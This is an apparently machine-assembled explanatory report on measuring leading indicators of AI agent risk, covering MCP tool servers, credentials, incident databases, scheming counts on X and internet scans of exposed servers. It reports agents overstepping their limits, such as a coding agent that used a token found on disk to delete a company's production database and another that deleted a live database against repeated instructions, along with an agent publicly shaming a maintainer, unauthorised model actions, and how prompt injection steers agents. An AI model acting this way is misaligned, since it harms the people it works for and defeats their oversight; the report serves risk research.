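# Leading indicators of AI agent risk from security data on agent software

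## AI agents, their tools and what a leading indicator is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as opening a file, sending an email or running a command. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, but an agent with the right tools can also send it and pay the refund. Companies give agents credentials for databases, mailboxes and cloud accounts to do this kind of work. Outside researchers gather data on these setups by scanning the internet for programs that offer tools to agents, checking whether those programs ask for a login, reading published code, and counting reported flaws and attacks.

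A leading indicator of agent risk would be a count from security data that changes before harm occurs, early enough for somebody to act. It is unsettled whether any existing count qualifies. Most studies describe agent software at one moment, and few check later which of the worrying cases led to harm.

### One request, step by step

Most of the tools that outsiders can study use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI and Google support it too, and Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, treats it as the dominant open protocol of its kind. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026. (Automated systems can download the same kit over and over, so this is a measure of activity and a poor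 guide to the number of users.)

Suppose a developer asks an agent in a code editor to delete old test records from a company database. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the editor is the host, the application that holds the conversation and decides which connections to allow. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host starts one client, a small connector that exchanges messages only with that server. Under the design in MCP's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the information it needs for its work, and the full conversation stays with the host.

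The client first sends the database server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The list might contain one tool that runs a query and another that deletes a database. The host passes this list to the model along with the developer's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server in a `tools/call` request.

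The host may stop at this point and ask the developer to confirm. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "should" always be a human who can refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation that a software maker can set aside for a reason, unlike "must", which is binding. Some hosts do set it aside, at least when the user asks. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that skips the permission prompts and has the word "dangerously" in its name.

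If the call goes ahead, it usually needs credentials, often two separate ones. One may be proof that the client has a right to use the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this check optional. A server on the network that requires a login rejects the client's first request and specifies the permission needed, such as `files:read`. The user then approves the access in a browser, and the client receives a token that it attaches to every later request. This process uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited, revocable access without sharing a password. If the client tries to write with a token that only covers reading, the server refuses the request and specifies the missing permission.

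The other credential opens the database itself. The server has to hold this one, and servers tend to protect it less carefully than the first. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* found that many servers rely on a static credential, a long-lived key that works for anyone who has it until someone revokes it. These keys are often stored unencrypted in a settings file. On Apple computers, every user and program on the machine could read one popular host's settings file.

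After running the tool, the server returns the result to the client, and the host adds it to the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The cycle repeats until the model ends the task. Nothing in the context reliably separates the user's instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The text can be a web page, an email, a tool's result or a tool's description, and the attacker doesn't need access to the user's machine.

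*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of attack on MCP to this mixture of plain language and executable action. Stein adds that an injected instruction does damage only if the agent encounters it, which is more likely when the agent browses the open web. The agent must also have a tool that can carry out the instruction, so an agent with read-only access may be fooled without deleting any records.

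### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can run locally or remotely. A local server is a software package on the user's machine that the host starts when needed. It runs under the user's identity, with access to the user's files, and other computers cannot reach it. A remote server runs elsewhere and answers requests over a network. Developers commonly put remote servers on commercial hosting platforms, and Padilla points out that several of these give every program a public web address without requiring a login. Unless the developer adds a login, anyone who finds the address can use the server.

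Outsiders can therefore scan remote servers that are reachable from the internet. A scanner sends the same `tools/list` request that a client would, and an open server replies with a list of its tools. This list may be incomplete, because a server may show fewer tools to a scanner without a login than to a customer with more permissions.

Scanners cannot detect local servers, so researchers count them indirectly, through published code and package downloads. As Stein acknowledges, a download does not show whether any agent ever called the tool. Adding the counts of local and remote servers together does not solve the problem, because a local server typically serves one client while a remote server serves many, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. A thousand new local servers therefore represent a very different amount of agent activity from a thousand new remote ones.

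### From use to harm

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to run their business. The agent, which was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the editor Cursor, deleted them in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents.

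Nobody had attacked PocketOS. The agent found a long-lived token in a file on disk and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud host, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane of PocketOS says that the company had no idea the same token could also delete its stored data. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but its programming interface carried them out at once. (Railway has since added the same delay there, and it recovered the data. Until then the newest backup that PocketOS could use was three months old.)

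The PocketOS case has the parts that most agent incidents seem likely to share. Three conditions come first: usage volume, because someone has to be running agents on real work; weak protection, here a working key in an ordinary file; and wide permissions, here a key for domains that could also destroy a database. Then an event, either an attack or, as at PocketOS, the agent's own error, leads to harm. If a criminal had planted the delete instruction in a web page, everything before and after that event could have been the same.

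Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions in the chain gives only a rough estimate of the risk, because the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose that, of 10,000 agents, a tenth can reach a loose key and a tenth work with keys that can delete data. If the two conditions are unrelated, about 100 agents meet both, and a single mistake by any of them could delete a database. If the same careless teams are responsible for both conditions, the number is closer to 1,000. Surveys that measure each condition on a different sample can't distinguish these cases.

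Four kinds of signal relate to different parts of the chain. Protocol adoption (downloads, published servers, servers that answer on the internet) is the closest measure of usage volume available to outsiders. Data on credentials, such as how many servers ask for no login and how many keys have leaked, measure weak protection. Data on permissions measure what an agent could do if something went wrong. Stein found that tools which change things, as opposed to reading or analysing them, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Reported flaws and observed exploits cover two parts of the chain, because a flaw in a server's code is another form of weak protection, while an exploit means that an attacker is already active.

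None of the four tracks how often agents make serious mistakes unprompted. That frequency depends mostly on the underlying model, and such a mistake was the decisive event at PocketOS. A census of MCP servers would also have missed the case because the agent used Railway's interface directly. An agent that can run arbitrary commands can use any key it finds, whatever tools are on its official list.

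### What makes an indicator lead

The idea of a leading indicator comes to this field from economics and workplace safety. Economists sort statistics by whether they usually change direction before, with or after the economy. Safety specialists use the term more loosely. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, contrasts counts of past injuries, which lag, with measures of the events and habits that come before injuries, such as how long a firm takes to respond to a hazard report. According to OSHA's *leading indicators meeting summary*, some of the people the agency consulted complained that the term has no clear, widely held definition.

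For agents a narrower definition is workable. A leading indicator is a quantity measured now that changes the probability of incidents in a stated later period. In symbols, a reading *X* taken at time *t* leads if

$$P(\text{incident between } t+a \text{ and } t+b \mid X_t, K_t) \neq P(\text{incident between } t+a \text{ and } t+b \mid K_t)$$

where *K* is what everyone knew already, including past incidents and usage volume, *a* is the time people need in order to respond, and *b* is the end of the period in question. The *K* is what gives the definition its teeth. Nearly every count connected with agents has risen since 2024, incidents among them, and two rising lines will correlate whether or not one says anything about the other.

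The number of databases that agents deleted last quarter is a lagging indicator. It still belongs in *K*, because trouble tends to persist and past counts can therefore help a forecast. A wave of attackers trying stolen keys tonight is a coincident indicator. It helps whoever is on duty but is of little use to a regulator planning for next year. A vulnerability statistic on its own describes only the systems tested, at the time of the test. Padilla probed 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. That count would start to become an indicator if someone repeated it and then checked whether incidents followed.

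A useful indicator also needs a causal link to harm. OSHA gives the example of a car plant where workers kept tripping over tools, so the manager began tracking daily floor clean-ups. In one version of the example, people keep tripping even though the crew cleans up every afternoon, because the floor is cluttered again by morning. The share of MCP servers with a login could mislead in the same way if the logins protect harmless weather tools while the keys that grant powerful access are stored in files elsewhere.

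An indicator must also be measured the same way each time, which is hard with software this new. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the handshake that used to open every connection. A scanner that identifies servers by their reply to that handshake would miss servers that support only the new version, so its count could fall while the real number rose. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, describes how economists gave candidate statistics lower scores for breaks of this kind.

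An indicator must also arrive early enough to be useful. In one encouraging example, a volunteer's MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four to eight months before Anthropic and OpenAI built the same connection into their own products, which Stein dates to April and August 2025. This is a single example, and it anticipates adoption, not harm. Early indicators also tend to be noisier. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 47 leading economic series in Zarnowitz averaged 57 for smoothness, against 87 for the series that move with the economy. Averaging over several months smooths a noisy series but can use up part of the warning time.

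Last, an indicator must have a record of predicting events, and agent data are weakest on this condition. The economists could test their series on figures from 1947 to 1980, a span with several recessions, and penalise those that gave false signals. They also had agreed dates for the start and end of each recession. MCP only turned two in November 2026, so its data cover a much shorter period, and nobody can score a warning without first deciding which events it should have predicted.

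## Counting the incidents that the indicators are meant to predict

Nobody keeps an agreed list of agent incidents comparable to economists' agreed dates for recessions. Several groups keep their own lists, with very different totals. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database, a public archive that relies on volunteer contributors, held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. These figures come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which compares how the two collections work. Neither collection is specific to agents. By autumn the OECD's monitor listed about 18,700 incidents and hazards combined.

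Definitions explain part of the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harm and near misses. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and classes an event that could plausibly have led to harm as a hazard. Collection methods matter too. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles into events and language models to select the events that qualify. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. At the AI Incident Database, human editors review the submissions, and 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 received so far. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents would fall even if AI had become no safer.

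It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If a faulty update makes a coding agent delete files at 500 companies, an analyst could count one incident or 500. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as unresolved. This already affects real counts. For example, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is a single entry in the OECD's monitor but covers more than 300 cases from July 2026.

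Incident lists also overlap little. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 incidents from the AI Incident Database with 20 from a similar archive, the AIAAIC repository. All had "agent" in the title, and only six were in both archives. A wider search of the archives' 3,754 records found 695 agent failures, under a broad definition that includes some chatbots. They then checked 280 of the records that the search had passed over and found 23 more. At that rate, the search missed over 200.

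### How an event becomes public

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled *The Agent Incident Registry*, a list of incidents involving AI agents. They searched 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records, and found 602 candidates. They linked candidates as possible duplicates if they shared identifiers, sources or dates, or had similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation.

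The registry separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated harm, which someone has only shown to be possible. One case of realized harm is from July 2025, when a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. Kumar and colleagues labelled that case as demonstrated because they found no documented harm to a customer.

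Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. This total includes accidents with physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on an AI system's bad output. In 336 records a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involve realized harm.

It is tempting to read the 24% as the chance that a failing agent does damage. But the share mostly reflects how events became public, as the full list shows:

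| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: somebody observed an attack or an attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: the system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: somebody reported a flaw so that the maker could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 2 of those 199 records involve harm, which is unsurprising because people disclose flaws responsibly in order to prevent it. Safety failures, by contrast, usually become public because something broke. If researchers had reported twice as many flaws, with harm equally rare among them, the share of all records involving harm would have dropped from 38% to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

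A single website can also change the share of records with realized harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realized harm. Leaving it out raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Among the 336 records, realized harm appears in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers disclosed, while most of the fully autonomous ones are attacks and safety failures. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full list so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the rates of realized harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

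For these reasons they decline to give failure rates. A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or tasks attempted, and public disclosures don't supply one. People also seldom report the occasions when a safeguard worked. And one record can stand for a single victim or for a malware campaign with thousands of downloads. (The registry has weaknesses of its own. One curator made or settled the first labels, and the second reviewer could see them. The team's employer also sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

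Of the 81 realized harms, 44 came from attacks in the wild, 34 from safety failures without an attacker, and three from disclosures and demonstrations. Data about attackers can therefore help predict only a little over half of these harms, and would not have helped predict a case like PocketOS.

### What users post on X

Lists built from news and security advisories miss most of the smaller incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looks for these on X, where users post screenshots of agents misbehaving. Its Loss of Control Observatory grew out of *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users did not intend. The study also counts behaviour that is covert or pursues unintended goals, but not both, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

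The study covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A keyword search found 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, contained a term suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates reduced them to 698 incidents.

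On 52 test posts, scores from the language model Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But most incidents only just qualified, with 516 of the 698 scoring exactly 5. Only one scored 8. In that case, the maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him.

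The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two baselines. Posts that passed the first filter, their measure of discussion of scheming, grew 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold.

The discussion baseline corrects only for growth in how much people on X talk about scheming. Incidents per discussion post almost tripled, so that growth doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents, and something else changed as well.

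More people may simply have been using agents. The baseline doesn't measure usage, and a run of new coding agents and agent frameworks came out during those five months. The baseline also can't correct for better evidence. A user who posted a vague complaint in October may have known by March to include the full transcript, which would move the same event from a 4 to a 5. Coding agents leave a written log that is easy to screenshot, so a shift from chatbots to coding agents could have the same effect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these explanations from a real change in how models behave.

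In July 2026 the Observatory recorded 306 incidents, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The average over the 30 days to 7 August was 11.3 a day, the highest so far, and the total stood at 1,664 on 9 August. Both of these figures come from DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news brief. (Press reports conflict on whether the total covers only 2026 or all the data since October 2025.)

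July's 306 incidents work out at 9.9 a day, almost the same as the 10.0 a day that the study found in the month to 12 March. Unless the Observatory changed its method in between, July looks like a return to the level of early spring after a quieter June, although the press presented it as a new peak, as in The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). News stories may also have raised the count by prompting people to post about their own agents. Around the same time, news broke that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions against real systems, as IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes.

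The Observatory believes it undercounts incidents, according to Eastern Eye. It counts an incident only if somebody notices the behaviour, sees that it matters and posts about it publicly on X. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, so an agent that mishandles invoices in an accounts department is much less likely to appear in the data.

### Use, harm and reporting

Mengesha and colleagues argue that any raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, which can be written as a product:

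$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{usage volume} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share reported}$$

Take some invented numbers. In the first year, agents carry out 10 million tasks and one task in 10,000 does harm, which makes 1,000 incidents. The public hears of 10% of them, so there are 100 reports. In the second year agents carry out 20 million tasks, again with one harmful task in 10,000, which makes 2,000 incidents. Journalists are now more interested and the public hears of 15%, so there are 300 reports. Reports have tripled because use doubled and reporting rose by half:

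$$\frac{3}{2 \times 1.5} = 1$$

Harm per use did not change. Someone who wrongly assumed that 10% of incidents were still being reported would infer 3,000 incidents and conclude that agents had become 50% more dangerous per use. Someone who looked only at harm per use could miss that the number of incidents doubled in the second year, which an insurer or a regulator would care about.

Mengesha and colleagues applied the separation to a real case, though one about chatbots rather than agents. They estimated how often US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. These conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad responses rose 1.7-fold, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to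 33%.

These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's figures to the whole industry. Allowing for plausible errors, Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. Incident databases would have been a much worse guide. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. A language model's estimate of the number of cases those entries described rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because two entries summarised large numbers of conversations.

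The method needs some measure of use, and it works poorly for deliberate attacks because attackers don't disclose how often they try and failed attempts mostly go unreported. In a separate test on cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether the risk was rising or falling. This is a problem for agent forecasts because many of the registry's realized harms began with an attacker.

The share of events reported is the hardest of the three to estimate. An event reaches a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, keeps a record and tells somebody else. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of the events passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. A small improvement at one stage, such as better logs, could noticeably raise the count even if the amount of harm stayed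 the same.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which news-based counts can be checked against a fuller record, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with monthly counts from the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero, but the database's count rose because the press was covering the story. There is no equivalent of the California record for agents, so nobody can check how far a news-based count is from the true number.

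AI companies may also know of many unreported events. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Axios. Many of these may have harmed nobody, but if the companies published even a tenth of them, every public count of AI incidents would rise sharply.

### Events that have not surfaced yet

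Incident counts for recent months are nearly always too low, because some incidents have not yet been reported. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its press reports, though a few very late reports account for much of that average. The curve they fitted to the delays implies that about half the reports appear within 17 days. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day.

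Epidemiologists have the same trouble with infections and deal with it by nowcasting, which means estimating how many events have already happened, including those that nobody has reported yet. In its simplest form,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{F(d)}$$

where *n* is the number of events from a given month reported so far, *d* is the time since that month, and *F(d)* is the share of reports that normally arrive within that time. On the curve for self-driving cars, about 59% arrive within 30 days. If the database shows six incidents for a month that ended 30 days ago, the estimate is 6 / 0.59, or about ten. After 180 days about 82% have arrived, so the correction is much smaller. Abraham and colleagues adjusted only the latest six months of their self-driving data and the latest four months of their deepfake data.

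Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If editors clear a backlog or a new law speeds up disclosure, reports arrive sooner than past delays predict, and the method overestimates the number of new events. It also estimates only the events that will eventually become public.

Because of delays, the date an incident enters a database is an unreliable guide to when it happened. The AI Incident Database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), almost half again as many as the 101 it added from August to October 2025. But Atherton (2025) explains that some incidents in the earlier batch had surfaced late or waited to be processed, and the same may be true of the later batch.

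Some agent incidents probably become known much sooner than others. A developer may post about a deleted folder within minutes, while a company may need months to discover that an agent leaked its customer records, and longer to disclose it. If an indicator gives a warning in March, an agent leaks data in April and the leak becomes public in September, anyone who checks in May will wrongly record a false alarm. To test the indicator fairly, researchers have to date each incident by when it happened and wait for late reports.

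### Outcomes a forecaster could adopt

The EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, both define AI incidents, but a forecaster who adopted either definition would have very few events to work with. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 is narrower in most respects, although it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer and nobody has yet been harmed. Companies report these incidents to the authorities, but nobody has a general duty to publish the reports, so outsiders could rarely tell whether a forecast had come true.

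By contrast, the Observatory finds hundreds of cases a month in posts on X, which users can publish within minutes. However, most of the harm in the 2025–26 data was minor or easy to undo, and a change in X's user base or in the model that scores the posts could make counts from different periods hard to compare. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest treating such behaviour as an early sign of worse incidents, much as aviation treats near misses. The count would then be an indicator, and researchers would need another outcome for it to predict.

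A forecaster could instead count everything in the Agent Incident Registry, including flaws and demonstrations. This gives more events but makes the forecast partly circular, because reported vulnerabilities are one of the indicators under test and would also be a large part of the outcome. A busy year for security researchers would raise both, and the indicator would seem to work even if no agent had harmed anyone.

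The best outcome to predict for now is probably the agent-driven incident, an event in which an agent's action caused real harm, whether or not an attacker steered the agent. This definition is close to what the registry's 81 cases record, and it excludes harmless demonstrations but includes accidents like the one at PocketOS. The main drawback is that there are few cases to count. The registry has averaged fewer than two a month since the start of 2023, so chance alone could double the count from one month to the next. The count also still depends on what share of incidents is reported. Recording attacks and unprompted errors separately would help, since an indicator that predicts one may be useless for the other, but it would leave even fewer cases in each series.

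The most informative choice would be a rate within a defined group. Mengesha and colleagues recommend framing questions this way, with a stated population, exposure, harm and period. For example, one could measure what share of companies that let coding agents change live databases lose data to an agent each quarter. Results from repeated surveys of the same companies would depend much less on press interest. Somebody would have to recruit the companies, persuade them to admit embarrassing losses and pay for the surveys, and it would take years to collect enough data to test an indicator.

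## Protocol adoption and the number of servers exposed to the internet

Calculating the rate of harm per use requires a measure of use, which outsiders have to estimate from listings of MCP servers, public code, software downloads, and servers that respond over the internet. For 2026, these counts range from 640 to over 700 million because each method counts something different. Adoption could also be a warning sign if fast growth now leads to more incidents later.

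### Listings in registries

A registry is a catalogue where developers list MCP servers for others to find. Each entry usually has a name and a link to a software package or web address, but doesn't show whether anyone uses the server. The official MCP registry opened as a preview in September 2025. It had 9,652 entries on 24 May 2026, according to the news aggregator gentic.news, and about 78,000 on 5 December, according to AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*. Some of this eightfold rise may come from differences in how the two sites count.

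For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces in the summer of 2025, then used fixed rules to discard placeholders, unmodified copies, templates and abandoned projects. That left 8,060 servers, which together with 341 client programs made up the study's 8,401 projects. In a manual check of 500 entries, the filter was 93.5% accurate.

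On one marketplace, MCP Market, only 26% of the servers passed. It kept growing during the study while MCP.so, the largest, levelled off, so two people who each watched one marketplace would have disagreed about the trend. Many servers were also on several marketplaces. Adding up the valid servers on all six gives 19,346, more than twice the number of distinct servers. (Some of the study's figures are hard to believe. For example, it describes 21.9% of the valid servers as inactive for over a year, when MCP itself was less than a year old.)

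In 2026, the security company OX Security traced 15,465 server listings from five registries to only 5,095 hostnames, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Duplicate listings probably account for much of the difference, although several servers can also share one hostname.

Registries also miss servers. Calls to the MCP server of Neon, a database company, have grown by about 14% a week since August 2026, but APIs.io acknowledges in *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) that its catalogue did not include the server. Servers that companies build for internal use rarely have a public listing. A short list can also matter more than a long one if its servers are heavily used. Claude's directory had just over 950 servers in July 2026, and millions of people use them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

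### Code, downloads and calls

GitHub had 15,926 repositories with the tag `mcp-server` in May 2026, according to gentic.news. Owners choose whether to add the tag, and a tagged repository might contain a dozen servers or a practice project that nobody ever ran. Other search methods give different totals. VIPER-MCP, a study that Padilla cites, analysed 39,884 repositories. Public code is also an unreliable guide to remote servers, because an operator can run different code from what is in the repository.

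*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits from public package registries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. The figure covers kits for only five programming languages. Developers use the same kits to build clients and servers, so the total doesn't distinguish between them.

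The growth rate of monthly downloads is uncertain because sources disagree on the starting figure. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported over 400 million monthly downloads, while the MCP project reported close to 500 million. Growth from then until November was about 75% using Anthropic's figure, or about 40% using the project's.

AgentMarketIndex counts downloads of the server packages themselves, which came to 99 million in the 30 days before 5 December. It found download counts for only about a third of the listings, and ten listings account for 65% of the total. Two of the ten name `color-space` and `e2e`, general-purpose packages that plenty of unrelated software also uses. Two Amazon servers lower in the ranking have the same count, 1,289,880, presumably because both listings name the same package.

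The closest measure of use is the number of tool calls, which only the companies that run clients or servers can see. Some of them publish parts of it. PostHog, which makes analytics software, breaks down the calls to its own server by model and client in its *MCP leaderboard*. In August 2026, MCP calls by ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). (The foundation oversees MCP and has an interest in promoting it, and the January level may have been very low.)

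Downloads of the software kits quadrupled over roughly the same period. If agent incidents had also quadrupled, the rate per download would not have changed, but the rate per ChatGPT call would have fallen by 96%.

MCP is also only one of the ways agents act. AgentMarketIndex lists 136,559 services that use x402, a standard for automatic online payments. That is more than its MCP total, but each is a paid service and not necessarily a tool server. Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing work between agents, complements MCP, and one task can use both. Agents can also skip these protocols and run commands or call a company's API directly, as one did at PocketOS. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, interpret Anthropic's recent guidance as favouring command-line tools and similar methods for local work and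 keeping MCP for remote services. A drop in the number of local MCP servers could therefore mean only that agents had switched methods.

### Scanning the internet

Scans count exposed servers, meaning those anyone on the internet can reach, even if they require a login. Padilla reports that a May 2026 search on Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, returned about 21,000 MCP servers. Censys (2026) found that exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds, which includes much more than MCP, grew by 63% in nine months.

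Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates with signs of MCP. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these and found that one was not a real MCP server. The team counted each combination of IP address and port (a numbered channel on a machine) separately, so a server that runs on several machines counts several times. This seems to be common, since 387 of the 1,118 servers that the team examined more closely were redundant.

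*Exposed by Design* drew on eleven sources. The study's discovery program, Petrel, searched public logs of website security certificates for names containing "mcp". It also searched GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, the MCP registries Smithery, Glama and PulseMCP, and the scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan. After removing duplicate web addresses, it tried to open an MCP connection to each candidate. Padilla ran the whole process four times in July 2026:

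| Date | Candidates | Confirmed servers | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | not recorded | 72 | – |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 4.0% |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 11.8% |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 7.2% |

The runs confirmed 640 different servers, about 3% of the number on Censys. The count is lower partly because Petrel read at most 500 results per Censys query and confirmed only servers that responded. It also kept servers that refused to connect without a login as candidates rather than confirming them. The 640 therefore overrepresent servers that don't require a login, which matters a great deal for the study's login findings.

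The four totals do not show a trend in the number of MCP servers. The first run was a calibration with fewer sources. Between the second and third runs, the number of candidates rose by only 13%, but the number of confirmed servers more than tripled. The number of MCP servers worldwide surely didn't triple in three days, so Petrel probably became better at finding or reaching them.

Scans will also be harder to compare over time because the July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake and, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, sessions. Zhou and colleagues searched for the session label `mcp-session-id`, among other signs, to find servers. Older scanning methods may still work for a while because some new software, including the C# kit that Microsoft (2026) describes, also supports older clients. Anthropic is also testing tunnels that connect Claude to servers inside a company's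 private network without giving the servers a public address. If many companies adopt these tunnels, the number of exposed servers could fall while MCP use rises.

### Servers that vanish

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not answer on 24 July. Padilla attributes this churn mainly to short-lived deployments, such as previews of unfinished software, servers on developers' laptops that go offline, and automated tests that start a server and shut it down.

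Some of the 193 servers missing from the last run may still have been running. Ordinary turnover should bring roughly as many new servers as it removes, but the last run found only 25 that the previous one had not. It seems likelier that Petrel missed some live servers, perhaps because a connection failed or a server was slow to wake up, than that the population shrank by more than a third in three days. Two scans an hour apart would show how often Petrel misses live servers.

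The most dangerous servers were less likely to disappear. The study rated 41 of the 464 as critical, which mostly meant that anyone could run commands on them without logging in. Nine of these (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Padilla thinks critical servers tend to support real work, so their owners keep them running. That is plausible, but three days of data on 41 servers can't establish it. A server's disappearance also doesn't show that anyone fixed it, because the same code may reappear at another address.

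High churn distorts any series of counts. If conditions are steady, the number of servers online at a given moment is

$$N = \lambda \times L$$

where *λ* is the number of new servers per day and *L* is how many days they last on average. If 100 servers appear each day and last ten days, a perfect scan finds 1,000. If hosting companies start deleting idle servers after five days, it finds 500, even though developers are creating servers as fast as before. A single scan is also far more likely to catch a server that runs for months than one that runs for an hour. The number exposed at some point during a year could be many times larger than any one scan suggests.

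Percentages can also mislead when the set of servers changes between runs. In Padilla's data, the number of critical servers fell from 41 in the third run to 35 in the fourth, but their share rose from 8.8% to 11.8%. The share rose only because so many other servers dropped out. Researchers can avoid mistaking such a rise for growing danger by revisiting the same servers and reporting separately on those that stayed, left and arrived.

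### Who hosts remote servers

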